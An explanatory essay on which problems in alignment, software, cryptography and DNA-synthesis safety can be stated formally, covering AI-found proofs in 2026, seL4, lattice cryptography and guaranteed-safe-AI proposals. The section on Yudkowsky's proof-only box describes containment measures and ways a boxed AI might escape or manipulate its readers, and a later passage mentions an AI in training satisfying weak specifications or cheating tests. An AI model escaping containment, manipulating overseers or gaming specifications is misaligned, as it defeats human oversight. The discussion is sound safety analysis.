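# How much of alignment and other consequential problems can be stated formally

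## The objection, and what a formal statement is

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. One of the more cautious proposals for getting AI's help with this problem is to build a system that only proves mathematical theorems. Such a system looks safer than one that acts in the world, because it doesn't need to run a laboratory, manage a company or persuade anybody of anything. The usual objection is that it wouldn't help with the problems that matter most, in biology, in government and in alignment itself, because they aren't stated as theorems and nobody knows how to turn them into theorems. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved several of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics, so the dispute is now about which problems people can state exactly enough for a proof to exist, rather than whether a machine can find hard proofs.

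### Statements, proofs and proof checkers

A formal statement is a claim written in a language so exact that a computer can check a proof of it. "There are infinitely many primes" is an easy one. A prime is a whole number greater than 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself, and "infinitely many" comes down to this: whatever number n you pick, some prime is larger than n. In Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics, the claim takes one line:

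`theorem primes_infinite : ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p, n < p ∧ Nat.Prime p := by sorry`

The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there exists" and ∧ means "and". The word `sorry` marks where a proof is still missing. Euclid's proof that there is always a prime larger than n can replace it. Let m be one more than the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n, and let p be the smallest divisor of m that is greater than 1. This p is prime, because any smaller divisor of p (other than 1) would also divide m. If p were n or less, it would divide both the product and m, so it would divide their difference, 1, which no prime does. Hence p is larger than n.

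A proof checker, such as the one in Lean, is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms. Checking a proof this way requires no mathematical taste and no trust in whoever wrote it, so it suits machine-written proofs.

Now suppose the claim is "this policy is fair", where the policy is a rule for filling places at an oversubscribed school. Fair might mean that every applicant has the same chance. It might mean that the school never turns away a child in favour of one who lives further away, or that each district gets places in proportion to its children. A rule that meets one definition will usually violate another. The checker can't check the claim until somebody picks a definition. The claim then becomes a formal statement, and perhaps an easy one to prove.

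A claim can be stated long before anyone proves it. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, concerns the zeta function, a function of complex numbers that encodes how the primes are distributed. A Lean file of open problems from the American Institute of Mathematics summarises the hypothesis as saying that any zero of the function whose real part lies strictly between 0 and 1 has real part exactly 1/2. In place of a proof, the file has `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing one. The formal statement is short because it relies on definitions in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which took substantial work to write. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes that work, which gave Mathlib a formal statement of the hypothesis although no one had proved it. Google DeepMind has since set up a catalogue of unproved conjectures in Lean, according to the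 Lean FRO, the organisation that develops the language.

A checked proof can make mathematicians certain of a result well before they understand it. Kakaes, in *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on AI and mathematics for *Quanta*, describes a question about the six-dimensional sphere that had been open since 1947, which is whether one can label its points with complex numbers in a consistent way (a "complex structure"). An influential 1996 paper argued that one cannot, and human reviewers let the wrong paper stand for thirty years. In August 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's AI model Claude, announced that one can, and Boris Alexeev of OpenAI then proved a version of the statement formally. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid told Kakaes that the formal proof was making mathematicians confident in the result, but that they had only begun to digest the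 argument.

But the certainty covers only the exact statement that was checked. Suppose someone tries to state Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly adds a condition that the number also be odd. No number is both even and odd, so the statement is trivial to prove, and the checker will accept a proof that is valid but has no bearing on Goldbach's conjecture. Lean users discussed this problem on the Lean community (2025) forum, where one aim for a new checking tool was to settle how to specify a target theorem so that others can tell whether a proof proves that theorem.

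The check of the Riemann proof in November 2026 had two parts. According to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and separate checkers then validated the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two of the checkers have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified "both the statement and the proof". Checking the statement of a famous conjecture is manageable because generations of mathematicians agree on what the words mean, but it is harder when there is no such agreement.

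### The box that proves theorems and does nothing else

A proof-only AI is a system whose sole output is a proof of a statement that people chose in advance. The idea is much older than the ability to build one. In *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, Eliezer Yudkowsky presents the idea and the objection to it as a dialogue between two characters, Alice and Bob.

Alice begins with an AI that only answers questions. Bob replies that "do nothing except answer questions" is a goal that somebody has to build into the system correctly, and that it is hard to formalise. He also thinks the restriction gives up a lot, because an AI that could act in the world might protect people from other, more dangerous AIs, and it is much less clear how one that only answers questions would do so.

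So Alice proposes tighter restrictions. She puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link, but Bob worries about strategies nobody has thought of, perhaps ones that use the radio waves its own circuits emit. She runs it inside three layers of simulation and withholds all information about its hardware, but Bob objects that it could still manipulate the person who reads the answers. She withholds all information about people, but he says it could deduce a good deal from its own code. She then limits the answer to a few bits, fixes when it arrives so that the timing carries no message, and proposes to ask only which of two policies is better for getting the world out of danger from AI. Bob still refuses, because one such choice could steer the future towards a hostile AI, and the builders have no reason to trust the system's choice if they got its goals wrong.

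Alice's last design is very narrow. The system outputs proofs of predetermined theorems in ZF, the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms of set theory, from which nearly all ordinary mathematics follows. Each proof goes into a verifier, the verifier outputs 0 or 1, and thermite then destroys it. Bob agrees that this "might actually work".

This is because the design leaves the system little room to act. People set the question. If the verifier is sound, it outputs 1 only when a valid proof exists, so even a thoroughly hostile system cannot make a false theorem look true. The system can at most withhold a proof it could have given. Since nobody reads the proof, its contents cannot persuade or mislead anyone.

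Then Bob calls it useless. Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, and Bob asks how that is going to save the world. She says the box could carry mathematics beyond what people would manage in two hundred years. Bob answers from experience at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and which worked on agent foundations, the mathematical study of goals, beliefs, reasoning and decisions in idealised agents. Researchers there hardly ever knew exactly which theorem they wanted while not knowing whether it was true. By Bob's account that state of affairs had never lasted more than about seven days at a time. Most of the work lay in thinking up the theorems. If MIRI had owned the box for its whole history, Bob estimates, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead and MIRI's own would be ahead by "maybe a week or a month". (Alice's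 next idea, to let the system propose the theorems too, gives Bob a fresh set of worries.)

By "useless", Bob means that the box couldn't do anything decisive about the danger from AI. He dismisses anything less as one more contribution to a big pool. A tool could fail that standard and still be enormously valuable by anyone else's. The week-or-a-month figure is more informative, because it is about ordinary research progress in one highly mathematical field. But it is an insider's recollection from a time when proofs were hard to produce, and people who expect proofs to be hard may not write down many statements.

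### Three claims inside the objection

"You can't formalise the problems that matter" runs together three complaints, and a problem can suffer from any one of them alone.

The *definition gap* is the difference between what people mean by a word such as "fair" or "harm" and the formal definition that stands in for it. In the school example, suppose the board's bylaws define "fair" as giving places to the nearest children, and the board has a proof that its admissions program always follows this rule. The board knows what to prove, and the proof covers the actual code that assigns the places. Parents can still call the result unfair because richer families buy the houses near the school, and the proof does not rebut that objection.

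A *model gap* is a mismatch between the mathematical model a theorem is about and the physical, biological or trained system the model is meant to describe. It can exist even when the definitions are fine. For example, every term in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, has an agreed meaning, and the Clay Mathematics Institute chose the statement worth proving when it made the problem one of its Millennium Prize Problems. The proof that OpenAI announced in September 2026 shows that the equations can develop a singularity, a point where the speed of the fluid becomes infinite. Real water never reaches infinite speed. It consists of molecules, but the equations treat it as continuous, so they stop describing it at some point before the singularity. The theorem is still true, but an engineer who wanted to know about a real pipe would need a further argument about where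 the equations hold.

Bob's complaint concerns a third problem, the *choice of theorem*, which means deciding which definitions to adopt and which statements are worth proving. This can be the whole difficulty even in pure mathematics, where the terms are exact and there is no physical system to misdescribe. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, an essay written after the Riemann proof, treats good conjectures as a limited resource. Mathematicians have come up with new ones by struggling with old ones, because the struggle taught them which guesses were promising. A machine that settles the old conjectures very quickly could leave the field short of good new ones.

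The three are worth distinguishing because they have different remedies. A model gap needs measurement and experiment. A definition gap needs argument among the people who use the word, and often a political decision. Choosing theorems takes judgement about what would follow if a statement were true. Faster proofs help with each only indirectly, for instance by quickly showing that a proposed definition has an absurd consequence.

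### What AI can now prove

A few years ago, one could dismiss the proposal because no such prover existed. Kakaes reports that 10,000 autonomous AI agents, directed by OpenAI's mathematicians, found the Navier–Stokes singularity. The result settled one of the six Millennium problems then remaining. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced a stronger version by 20 November.

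Between those dates, on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts at once. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had tried an internal model on about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and that each solution took three hours of computing on average. One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns networks whose points must be coloured, where a rule on each link determines the colour of one end from the colour of the other. For example, if one end is red, the other must be blue. *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) compares the rules to conflicting seating requests at a wedding. The conjecture is that, given enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell networks where some colouring satisfies nearly all the rules from networks where no colouring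 satisfies more than a tiny fraction of them. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which researchers expect no efficient method. The proof also applies beyond colouring, because it establishes how well any efficient algorithm can do on every problem of satisfying as many constraints as possible.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed within seven weeks. In August Anthropic had reported that Claude could not resolve the hypothesis but had produced a smaller new result while trying. On 20 November Alpöge released the proof he had found with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean with no conventional paper. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) counts the hypothesis as the latest of hundreds of long-standing open problems that AI has solved since September. Other people soon shortened the code to 300,000 lines and then to 76,000,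 according to Defector.

People had stated all three of these problems beforehand, as well as the 4,000 on OpenAI's list. Mowshowitz notes that nobody can yet show that AI is better than mathematicians at making conjectures, but does not expect that to last long.

None of these systems is a proof-only AI, either. Claude and OpenAI's model are general systems that also write prose and software, so the results show that the skill exists but don't change the safety case for the box. Yudkowsky was alarmed by the Riemann proof, calling it the result that people had named in advance as the early warning of dangerously advanced AI. *Understanding AI* allows that he may be right, but also that such talent may not extend far beyond mathematics and code.

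### What such a prover would speed up

Jacob Hilton, who works on theoretical alignment, tried to predict what superhuman math AI would be useful for in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*. Hilton defines "vastly superhuman" mathematics as the ability to formally prove or disprove a statement within about two hours, provided that a human mathematician could have found an informal proof in about ten years. Hilton thought this plausible for the late 2020s or early 2030s.

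The autumn's results come close to meeting the test, and they came early. Three hours of computing per solution is about the right speed, and the Riemann hypothesis had gone unsolved for 167 years, far longer than the test's ten. But the test requires an answer to nearly any problem of that difficulty, and 4,000 attempts produced 722 manuscripts, so most of the list probably remains unsolved. No one knows how many of the remaining problems a person could have solved in a decade.

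Hilton expects such a system to upend mathematics, theoretical computer science and theoretical physics, but expects less change in other fields. Of these, cryptography, programming languages and formal verification (proving that software does what it should) would gain most, followed by areas such as experimental physics and computational chemistry. Progress in most experimental sciences would depend on robotics, coding and work that is harder to check, because missing theorems are not what holds them back. Theoretical alignment research would go much faster but "may still face philosophical hurdles". Hilton describes a world where AI is vastly superhuman at mathematics but still worse than people at most office jobs.

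That is a much milder verdict than Bob's, and two replies to Hilton give reasons to revise it in opposite directions. The first is that proofs are probably not the main bottleneck, even in the formal sciences, and that the bottleneck may instead be knowing what to prove. The second is that the number of formal statements people write depends on how much proofs cost. Some industries may build and test prototypes only because hiring a mathematician and waiting ten years would cost more. If stating a problem exactly were almost enough to solve it, those industries might start doing it. The second reply gives no example of such an industry, which weakens it a good deal, but the mechanism is sound. It means that today's shortage of formal statements is poor evidence of how many people could write if they had a reason to.

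Examining particular problems gets further than arguing about this in general. For each problem, one can ask what the formal statement is, what the proof establishes, what else must hold for the proof to matter, and what the statement leaves out. A recent result in physics shows how the answers can differ. Yang–Mills theory is the set of equations behind three of the four fundamental forces. Solving the Millennium problem about it requires showing that the theory exists as an exact mathematical object and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of existence.

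At first outsiders could not tell what statement had been proved. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), a blog post written during the day's confusion, says that OpenAI had not explained what "existence" meant, and raises the possibility that the proof covered only a small finite volume of space. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists compared the million-line Lean formalisation with the official problem and declared in November that the two corresponded, though they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page proof in English. So the proof establishes existence. It applies to nature only if the equations also describe real particles, which physicists already believed because of experiments, and the proof adds no evidence for that. The statement leaves out the mass gap. Edward Witten, who helped to write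 the official problem, calls the existence proof a very important milestone but doubts that it will change how physicists work. A proof of the mass gap might, because it could help to explain why quarks bind together into protons and neutrons, but Witten guesses that it is still "pretty far off".

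## Software and cryptography: problems that already come as formal statements

Programmers write in exact languages, whose rules fix what a program does with every input. This makes software easier to describe formally than fluids or elementary particles, for which physicists first have to find the equations and then check by experiment that nature follows them. But a program doesn't come with a specification, the formal statement of what it is supposed to do or never do. Writing one takes some care even for a tiny program.

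### Specifying a sort

An obvious specification for a program that sorts a list of numbers is that no number in the output may be larger than the one after it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. So does a program that always returns 1, 2, 3. A proof checker would accept a correctness proof for either program.

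The missing condition is that the output must be a rearrangement of the input, with each number appearing as many times as it did before. (It isn't enough to ask for "the same numbers", since a program could then turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3.) In Lean, the full specification for a program f is:

`∀ xs : List ℕ, (f xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (f xs).Perm xs`

Here `xs` is the input list, the `Pairwise` condition means that each number is no larger than those after it, and `Perm` means "is a rearrangement of".

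Together the two conditions allow only one output for each list, because the first number has to be the smallest in the input, the second has to be the smallest of what remains, and so on. But the specification doesn't limit how long the program takes. A program could meet it by trying every possible rearrangement until it finds one in order, and 20 different numbers have about 2.4 quintillion rearrangements. And if a shop sorts its customers by surname, the specification doesn't determine which of two Smiths comes first. Whether either omission matters depends on what the shop wants, and the checker has no information about that.

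### What the seL4 proof covers

The best-known proof about a program of practical importance concerns seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls access to the memory and processor and keeps other programs apart. Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed the proof in 2009. Their specification describes how the kernel should respond to each request a program can make, and they proved that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code never do anything the specification rules out. It follows that the kernel never crashes and that attackers can't exploit common programming errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Later proofs showed that, if the system's owner sets up the permissions correctly, one program can't read or alter another's data without permission.

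The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler translates C into machine code correctly, that about 600 lines of hand-written assembly code are right, and that the hardware behaves as its makers describe. In 2013 a further proof compared the machine code with the C directly, which removed the need to trust the compiler for one type of processor but not the need to trust the hardware. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in ordinary processors that let a program work out secret data from how long certain operations take. The kernel's specification doesn't describe timing at that level, so the theorem remained true but didn't rule out these attacks.

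The proof took about 20 person-years, nine of which went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel took a little over two person-years.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, later tested how much protection such proofs give in practice. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that verified components from its HACMS programme, including seL4, withstood sustained attack by expert hackers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. These tests supplement the proofs because hackers can attack the proofs' assumptions as well as the code. But Ammann adds that proof effort has scaled poorly with system size, and microkernels like seL4 are among the smallest important programs.

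### Programs that AI writes and proves

Labour on that scale is a large part of why so little software comes with a proof, and it is the obstacle that AI is most likely to reduce. Tegmark (2025), an MIT physicist, proposes what he calls "vericoding" in the short talk *Provably Safe AI*. A person writes the specification, and an AI writes both the program and a proof that the program meets it. The person then needs only a proof checker, which Tegmark puts at 300 lines of Python.

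In tests by Tegmark's team, AI models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in Rust, a widely used general language, and 27% in Lean. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications, roughly half of them new. The three rates are a poor guide to which language is best, because the sets of problems differ. Dafny also passes much of the reasoning to an automatic solver, whereas a Lean proof usually spells out more of the steps. Tegmark reports that on the easier task, where a person supplies the program and the AI only has to prove it correct, success rose from 68% to 96% within a year.

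Those figures date from 2025, and the Lean one is surely too low by now. In 2026 Claude turned the 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of checked Lean in 11 days, and proved about 30,300 smaller theorems along the way, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*. The seL4 proof ran to about 200,000 lines. Comparing line counts overstates what the machine did, because machine proofs can be far longer than necessary, as the Riemann proof was. Software, unlike mathematics, also keeps changing, and any change can break the proof. Even so, verifying a kernel of 8,700 lines seems very unlikely to take 20 person-years with a system capable of the Fermat proof.

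A harder problem is getting real programs into the proof checker at all. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* describes how the company, which sells this kind of work, translates Rust programs into Lean and proves theorems about the translation. One theorem is that a step in a cryptographic routine matches its mathematical definition and that none of 13 arithmetic operations in the step can overflow, or produce a number too big for the space that holds it. But the production version of that step used Rust features the translator couldn't handle, so the engineers rewrote its mathematical core as a simpler program and verified that instead.

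The company describes the two versions as equivalent. They may well be, but the translator can't process the original, so the theorem doesn't prove it. A model gap can therefore arise even within software. The company's method also excludes "unsafe" Rust, code in which a programmer has switched off some of the language's protections. Unsafe Rust occurs in parts of the code behind Signal, the messaging app that Tegmark's group is trying to verify. Runtime Verification recommends proving the critical core of a program and testing the rest in the ordinary way. A typical first project takes two engineers four to eight weeks and covers a single function or a small module.

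### ARIA's change of plan

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, has backed formal methods for AI with £59 million. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 with an idea related to Yudkowsky's box but far less restrictive. Powerful AI would act in important domains only through a "gatekeeper", a system that blocks actions unless there is mathematical evidence that they are safe.

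ARIA had set aside £18 million to fine-tune specialised AI models that could use the programme's tools. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, it cancelled plans to select teams for the money. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. General-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have most of the necessary skills anyway.

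His successor, Nora Ammann, published the revised plan in May 2026. It moves the £18 million into open-source tools for modelling systems, writing specifications and checking proofs. Ammann's second reason for the change of direction is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency also cancelled a planned call for projects on software that controls physical systems, and it is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware.

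The two reasons have different implications for a proof-only AI. AI systems became good at proving without ARIA having to fund the work. There is still no agreement to wait for proofs before letting AI act, and better provers won't bring one about by themselves.

Ammann argues that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends on "the specs and surrounding assumptions", so people have to read those closely. The programme is therefore funding tools that help people find hidden assumptions and odd cases. For the faulty sorting specification, such a tool might show the user a program that returns an empty list. Dalrymple points out that an AI in training would find it harder to cheat a proof checker than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. He is right about the proof, but an AI that gets to choose a weak specification can satisfy it with a valid proof and still deliver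 a useless program.

Some of the remaining work is hardly mathematical. A buyer needs a reason to believe that a proof applies to the version of the product they received. A specification for a power grid might include an acceptable risk of blackouts, and the people affected by blackouts have a claim to help set that risk. Ammann's plan funds research on both problems.

### The lattice results

Cryptographers have gone further than most programmers in defining what they want. One standard definition of secure encryption uses a game in which the attacker picks two messages, receives an encrypted copy of one, and guesses which it is. The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker does noticeably better than a coin toss, where "efficient" and "noticeably" have exact definitions.

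Nobody has proved that any public-key scheme (one that lets strangers communicate secretly without sharing a key beforehand) meets this definition. Such a proof would also show that P is different from NP, a famous open question in computer science. Cryptographers instead prove that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard. A new theorem in pure mathematics can therefore matter directly to banks and governments, because if it gives a fast method for solving that problem, they can no longer rely on the proof that the scheme is secure.

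The newest standards rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In one of these problems, learning with errors, somebody picks a secret list of numbers and publishes many equations that the numbers almost satisfy, each with a small random error. School algebra would recover the secret if there were no errors, but with them the best known methods take time that grows exponentially with the length of the list, even on a quantum computer. A quantum computer could break older systems such as RSA if someone built a large enough one.

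NIST, the US standards agency, therefore chose the lattice schemes ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures. Both use "structured" lattices, whose equations follow an algebraic pattern that speeds up computation. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, notes that Chrome and Safari already support ML-KEM and that the designs of Signal and iMessage include it.

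AI-assisted mathematics had affected cryptography before November. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that NIST was considering. One of Anthropic's researchers had developed the attack with the Claude Mythos Preview model. HAWK's designers then withdrew the scheme, according to *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026). In August a proof removed a threat to lattice-based cryptography. Daniel Simon, a researcher at Amazon, had claimed a fast quantum algorithm for a problem closely connected to lattices, which would have seriously threatened the lattice-based standards. Bernstein (2026) reported that within ten days Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry had a computer-checked proof that the amount of computation the algorithm needs, divided by its chance of success, is at least 2^(n/9), where n is the size of the problem. This bound grows exponentially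 with n, so the algorithm is not fast.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices from an internal Claude model, with proofs in Lean. The most important result is a quantum algorithm for certain problems about structured lattices. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), gives the algorithm's running time in terms of the degree, n, which is the size of each structured block, and the rank, k, which reflects how many blocks there are. If k stays fixed, the time grows roughly as n raised to a multiple of log n.

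This growth is far slower than expected. If we ignore the multiple and use base-2 logarithms, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises n^(log n) from 2^64 to 2^81, while 2^n rises from 2^256 to 2^512.

The multiple keeps the standards safe for now. It grows with k, and at n = 256 a multiple of only 16 turns 2^64 into 2^1024. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and raise k to reach higher security levels, and the new algorithm scales badly with k. CIRG estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions (the observable universe contains about 2^265 atoms). Older attacks on the standards are also infeasible, but they need far less computation than this one.

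The panel, which has 21 members according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, because their current systems are easier for a quantum computer to break. It expects somebody to improve the attack soon but doesn't know whether the improvements will reach the sizes in use. So it recommends choosing the highest security level an application can support, combining schemes that rest on different mathematics and standardising more alternatives. Ryan advised people who already use the standards to do nothing for now, since they are more likely to lose data through a mistake in a hurried change.

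The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices and more in unstructured ones, which the other three papers support. NIST (2026) announced on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. It also told organisations to move to those standards faster, and Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that it will retire older systems earlier than planned. Only part of that urgency comes from the lattice papers. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, warns against confusing the papers with separate discoveries by AI companies that affect some cryptography now in use, whose details the US government has kept secret.

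Lean could confirm the theorem about running time, but the theorem describes what happens as n grows without limit, and a bank's server uses n = 256. To apply the result to that size, the cryptographers had to optimise the algorithm and estimate the resources it would need, with help from AI models. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, notes more generally that a verified proof need not have the security implications people attribute to it. A more basic check is whether the formal theorem matches every claim in the published paper, and Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) points out that it may not. The theorem is still important. Within days it changed what experts think about a widely used family of systems, and hardly anybody had to argue about what "break" means.

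### A secure program and a harmless one

The isolation seL4 provides and the secrecy encryption provides are both properties of a single system under attack from outside. Proving either property requires an exact description of that system, which its makers have. It doesn't require a detailed description of the attacker, because the seL4 theorem covers every request that any program could make, and the encryption game covers every efficient strategy.

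Proving the reverse, that a program harms no other system anywhere, is much harder. Suppose a company runs a program that collects prices from online shops. Each request it sends is ordinary, but one shop has an old server with an undiscovered bug, and a certain sequence of ordinary requests makes the server delete its orders. To rule this out, the company would need the code of that server and of every other system its requests might affect, directly or through other machines. It would also need a definition of harm for each system, since deleting an order is harmful in one and routine in another.

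The company could instead prove something more limited, such as that its program contacts only the shops on a list, at most once a minute, and always in the form that the web's technical standards allow. A proof that the program never sends anything would be stricter, but such a program could not collect prices. The more limited theorem would prevent a good deal of damage. If the shops could also prove that their servers handle all such requests correctly, the two proofs together would cover both the program and the servers, but nobody has such a proof for the old server.

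Ammann suggests a different kind of specification, an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. That probability must come from a model of the program's surroundings, and a model that leaves out the bug will give the wrong limit. Ammann's plan includes monitors that check whether a running system's observations still fit the model. These would catch some errors, though the shop's first sign of trouble might be the missing orders.

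At least every system in this example is a computer running code that somebody could in principle obtain and read. A proof that a DNA synthesis machine can't cause harm would also have to describe the human body, which has no such code.

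## Biology: proving that a DNA synthesis machine cannot cause harm

A DNA synthesis machine makes DNA molecules from a sequence written in the letters A, C, G and T. Laboratories use these machines to study genes and develop vaccines, but someone could also use one to make part of a dangerous virus. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that secure hardware inside every such machine should start a job only after checking a proof that the job meets a formal safety specification. An AI could write the proofs without anyone having to trust it, for the same reason that nobody has to trust Yudkowsky's box. People would still write the specification, with help from AI.

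*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) divides the task into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the model. ARIA's programme began with the same idea. One of the paper's examples is DNA synthesis, where an AI would verify for each sequence that the "risk of harmful applications remains below a conservatively specified bound".

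### The statement, word by word

In Lean the claim might look like this:

`∀ s : Sequence, Makes machine s → risk s ≤ ε`

The arrow means "if … then", and ε is a small number such as one in a million. So for every sequence s, if the machine makes s, the risk from s is at most ε.

`Sequence` is easy to define, as a finite string of four letters. `Makes` is easy to define for the control software but harder for the whole machine, which has pumps and chemicals and sometimes puts in a wrong letter. Somebody also has to choose ε, and Dalrymple and colleagues would like society to set such limits by collective deliberation. It might be more sensible to limit the total risk over the machine's working life than the risk per sequence. If each sequence has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, a machine that makes a million sequences has a 63% chance of causing at least one.

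The main difficulty is `risk`, which presumably means the probability that s leads to harm. Defining it requires a definition of harm and a model that supplies the probability. Dalrymple and colleagues call harm a vague predicate, because people disagree about some cases. Suppose a gene therapy cures most patients but makes a few ill, and those few would have died without it. People could disagree about whether it harmed them. Researchers have proposed formal definitions of harm, but these are hard to apply in general.

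The probability also depends on who has the molecule. A fragment of a virus is less dangerous in a vaccine laboratory than in the hands of somebody who wants to hurt people. In the formula, the only input to `risk` is the sequence, so the definition must either assume the worst about every customer or average over customers, and averaging requires a model of who they are.

To deal with vague words, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and one of Dalrymple's co-authors, proposes in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that an AI learn to interpret a rule in ordinary language as a range of possible formal meanings, each with a probability. Suppose one reading of "harm" has a weight of 90% and gives a DNA sequence a risk of one in a million, while another has a weight of 10% and gives it a risk of one in a thousand. The weighted risk is about one in 10,000. This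 method includes the disagreement in the calculation, but the result depends almost entirely on the 10% weight, which somebody has to justify.

A machine that never makes anything would also satisfy the statement, just as a sorting program that always returns an empty list satisfies a requirement that its output be sorted. The specification in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* therefore also requires the system to accept sequences that could benefit human health, so it needs a definition of benefit too.

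### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson has written the most detailed criticism of these proposals. He doubts that formal verification will give strong guarantees about the physical world any time soon, though he doesn't dispute that it is useful. The synthesis machine is one of his main examples.

Dickson first points out that proofs are about symbols. Engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, and it guaranteed that the software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs. The guarantee didn't cover short circuits or the landing itself. By one analysis he cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so a perfect proof about the software would leave the other four fifths in place.

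Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this and count the model's possible errors as part of the risk. If the model has at most a 0.1% chance of going wrong on any day, and the proof shows that a system is safe in the model for a year, then the probability that the system is safe in reality is at least 0.999^365, or about 69%. That is far too low for a machine that might make a pathogen. The 0.1% also has to come from measurement. For a weather model, one can get it by comparing forecasts with the weather, but it is much less clear how to get it for a model of what new molecules do to people.

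Dickson's second objection is that harm depends on whole bodies and on societies. He argues that precisely predicting what a new virus will do to a person would require physically simulating the virus and the body over several years. The best cell simulation he could find, from 2022, covered 20 minutes in the life of a "minimal cell", a bacterium stripped of nearly every gene it can live without. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, each far more complicated. The number of people a virus hurts also depends on how people live and respond to an outbreak.

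The 20-minute figure is now out of date. Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, simulated the same bacterium's complete life cycle, including growth, DNA copying and division. According to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, the 105-minute cycle took six days to simulate on two graphics processors, and the simulated cells divided, on average, within two minutes of the real time. The simulation ran about 82 times slower than life, so simulating a year of one bacterium with fewer than 500 genes would take 82 years.

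The simulations are also less detailed than Dickson's account suggests. He describes the 2022 work as simulating a cell of two billion atoms. The lead researcher, Zaida Luthey-Schulten, told NVIDIA that the cell is that size, but the model didn't track individual atoms. *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* describes it as a kinetic model, which tracks how fast reactions happen. It also reports that the work identified 30 essential genes of unknown function. The 2026 simulation doesn't track individual atoms either. A separate group uses particles that each represent a few atoms. In *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* (2026), it modeled the cell at half its real diameter, and so about an eighth of its volume, to keep the computation manageable.

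Third, Dickson says that nobody can measure the starting conditions for a simulation, meaning the state of the body when the virus arrives. In 2024 scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes, and the map would describe only one person. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes part of this in a footnote: even a perfect theory of physics couldn't settle whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that physics alone doesn't supply.

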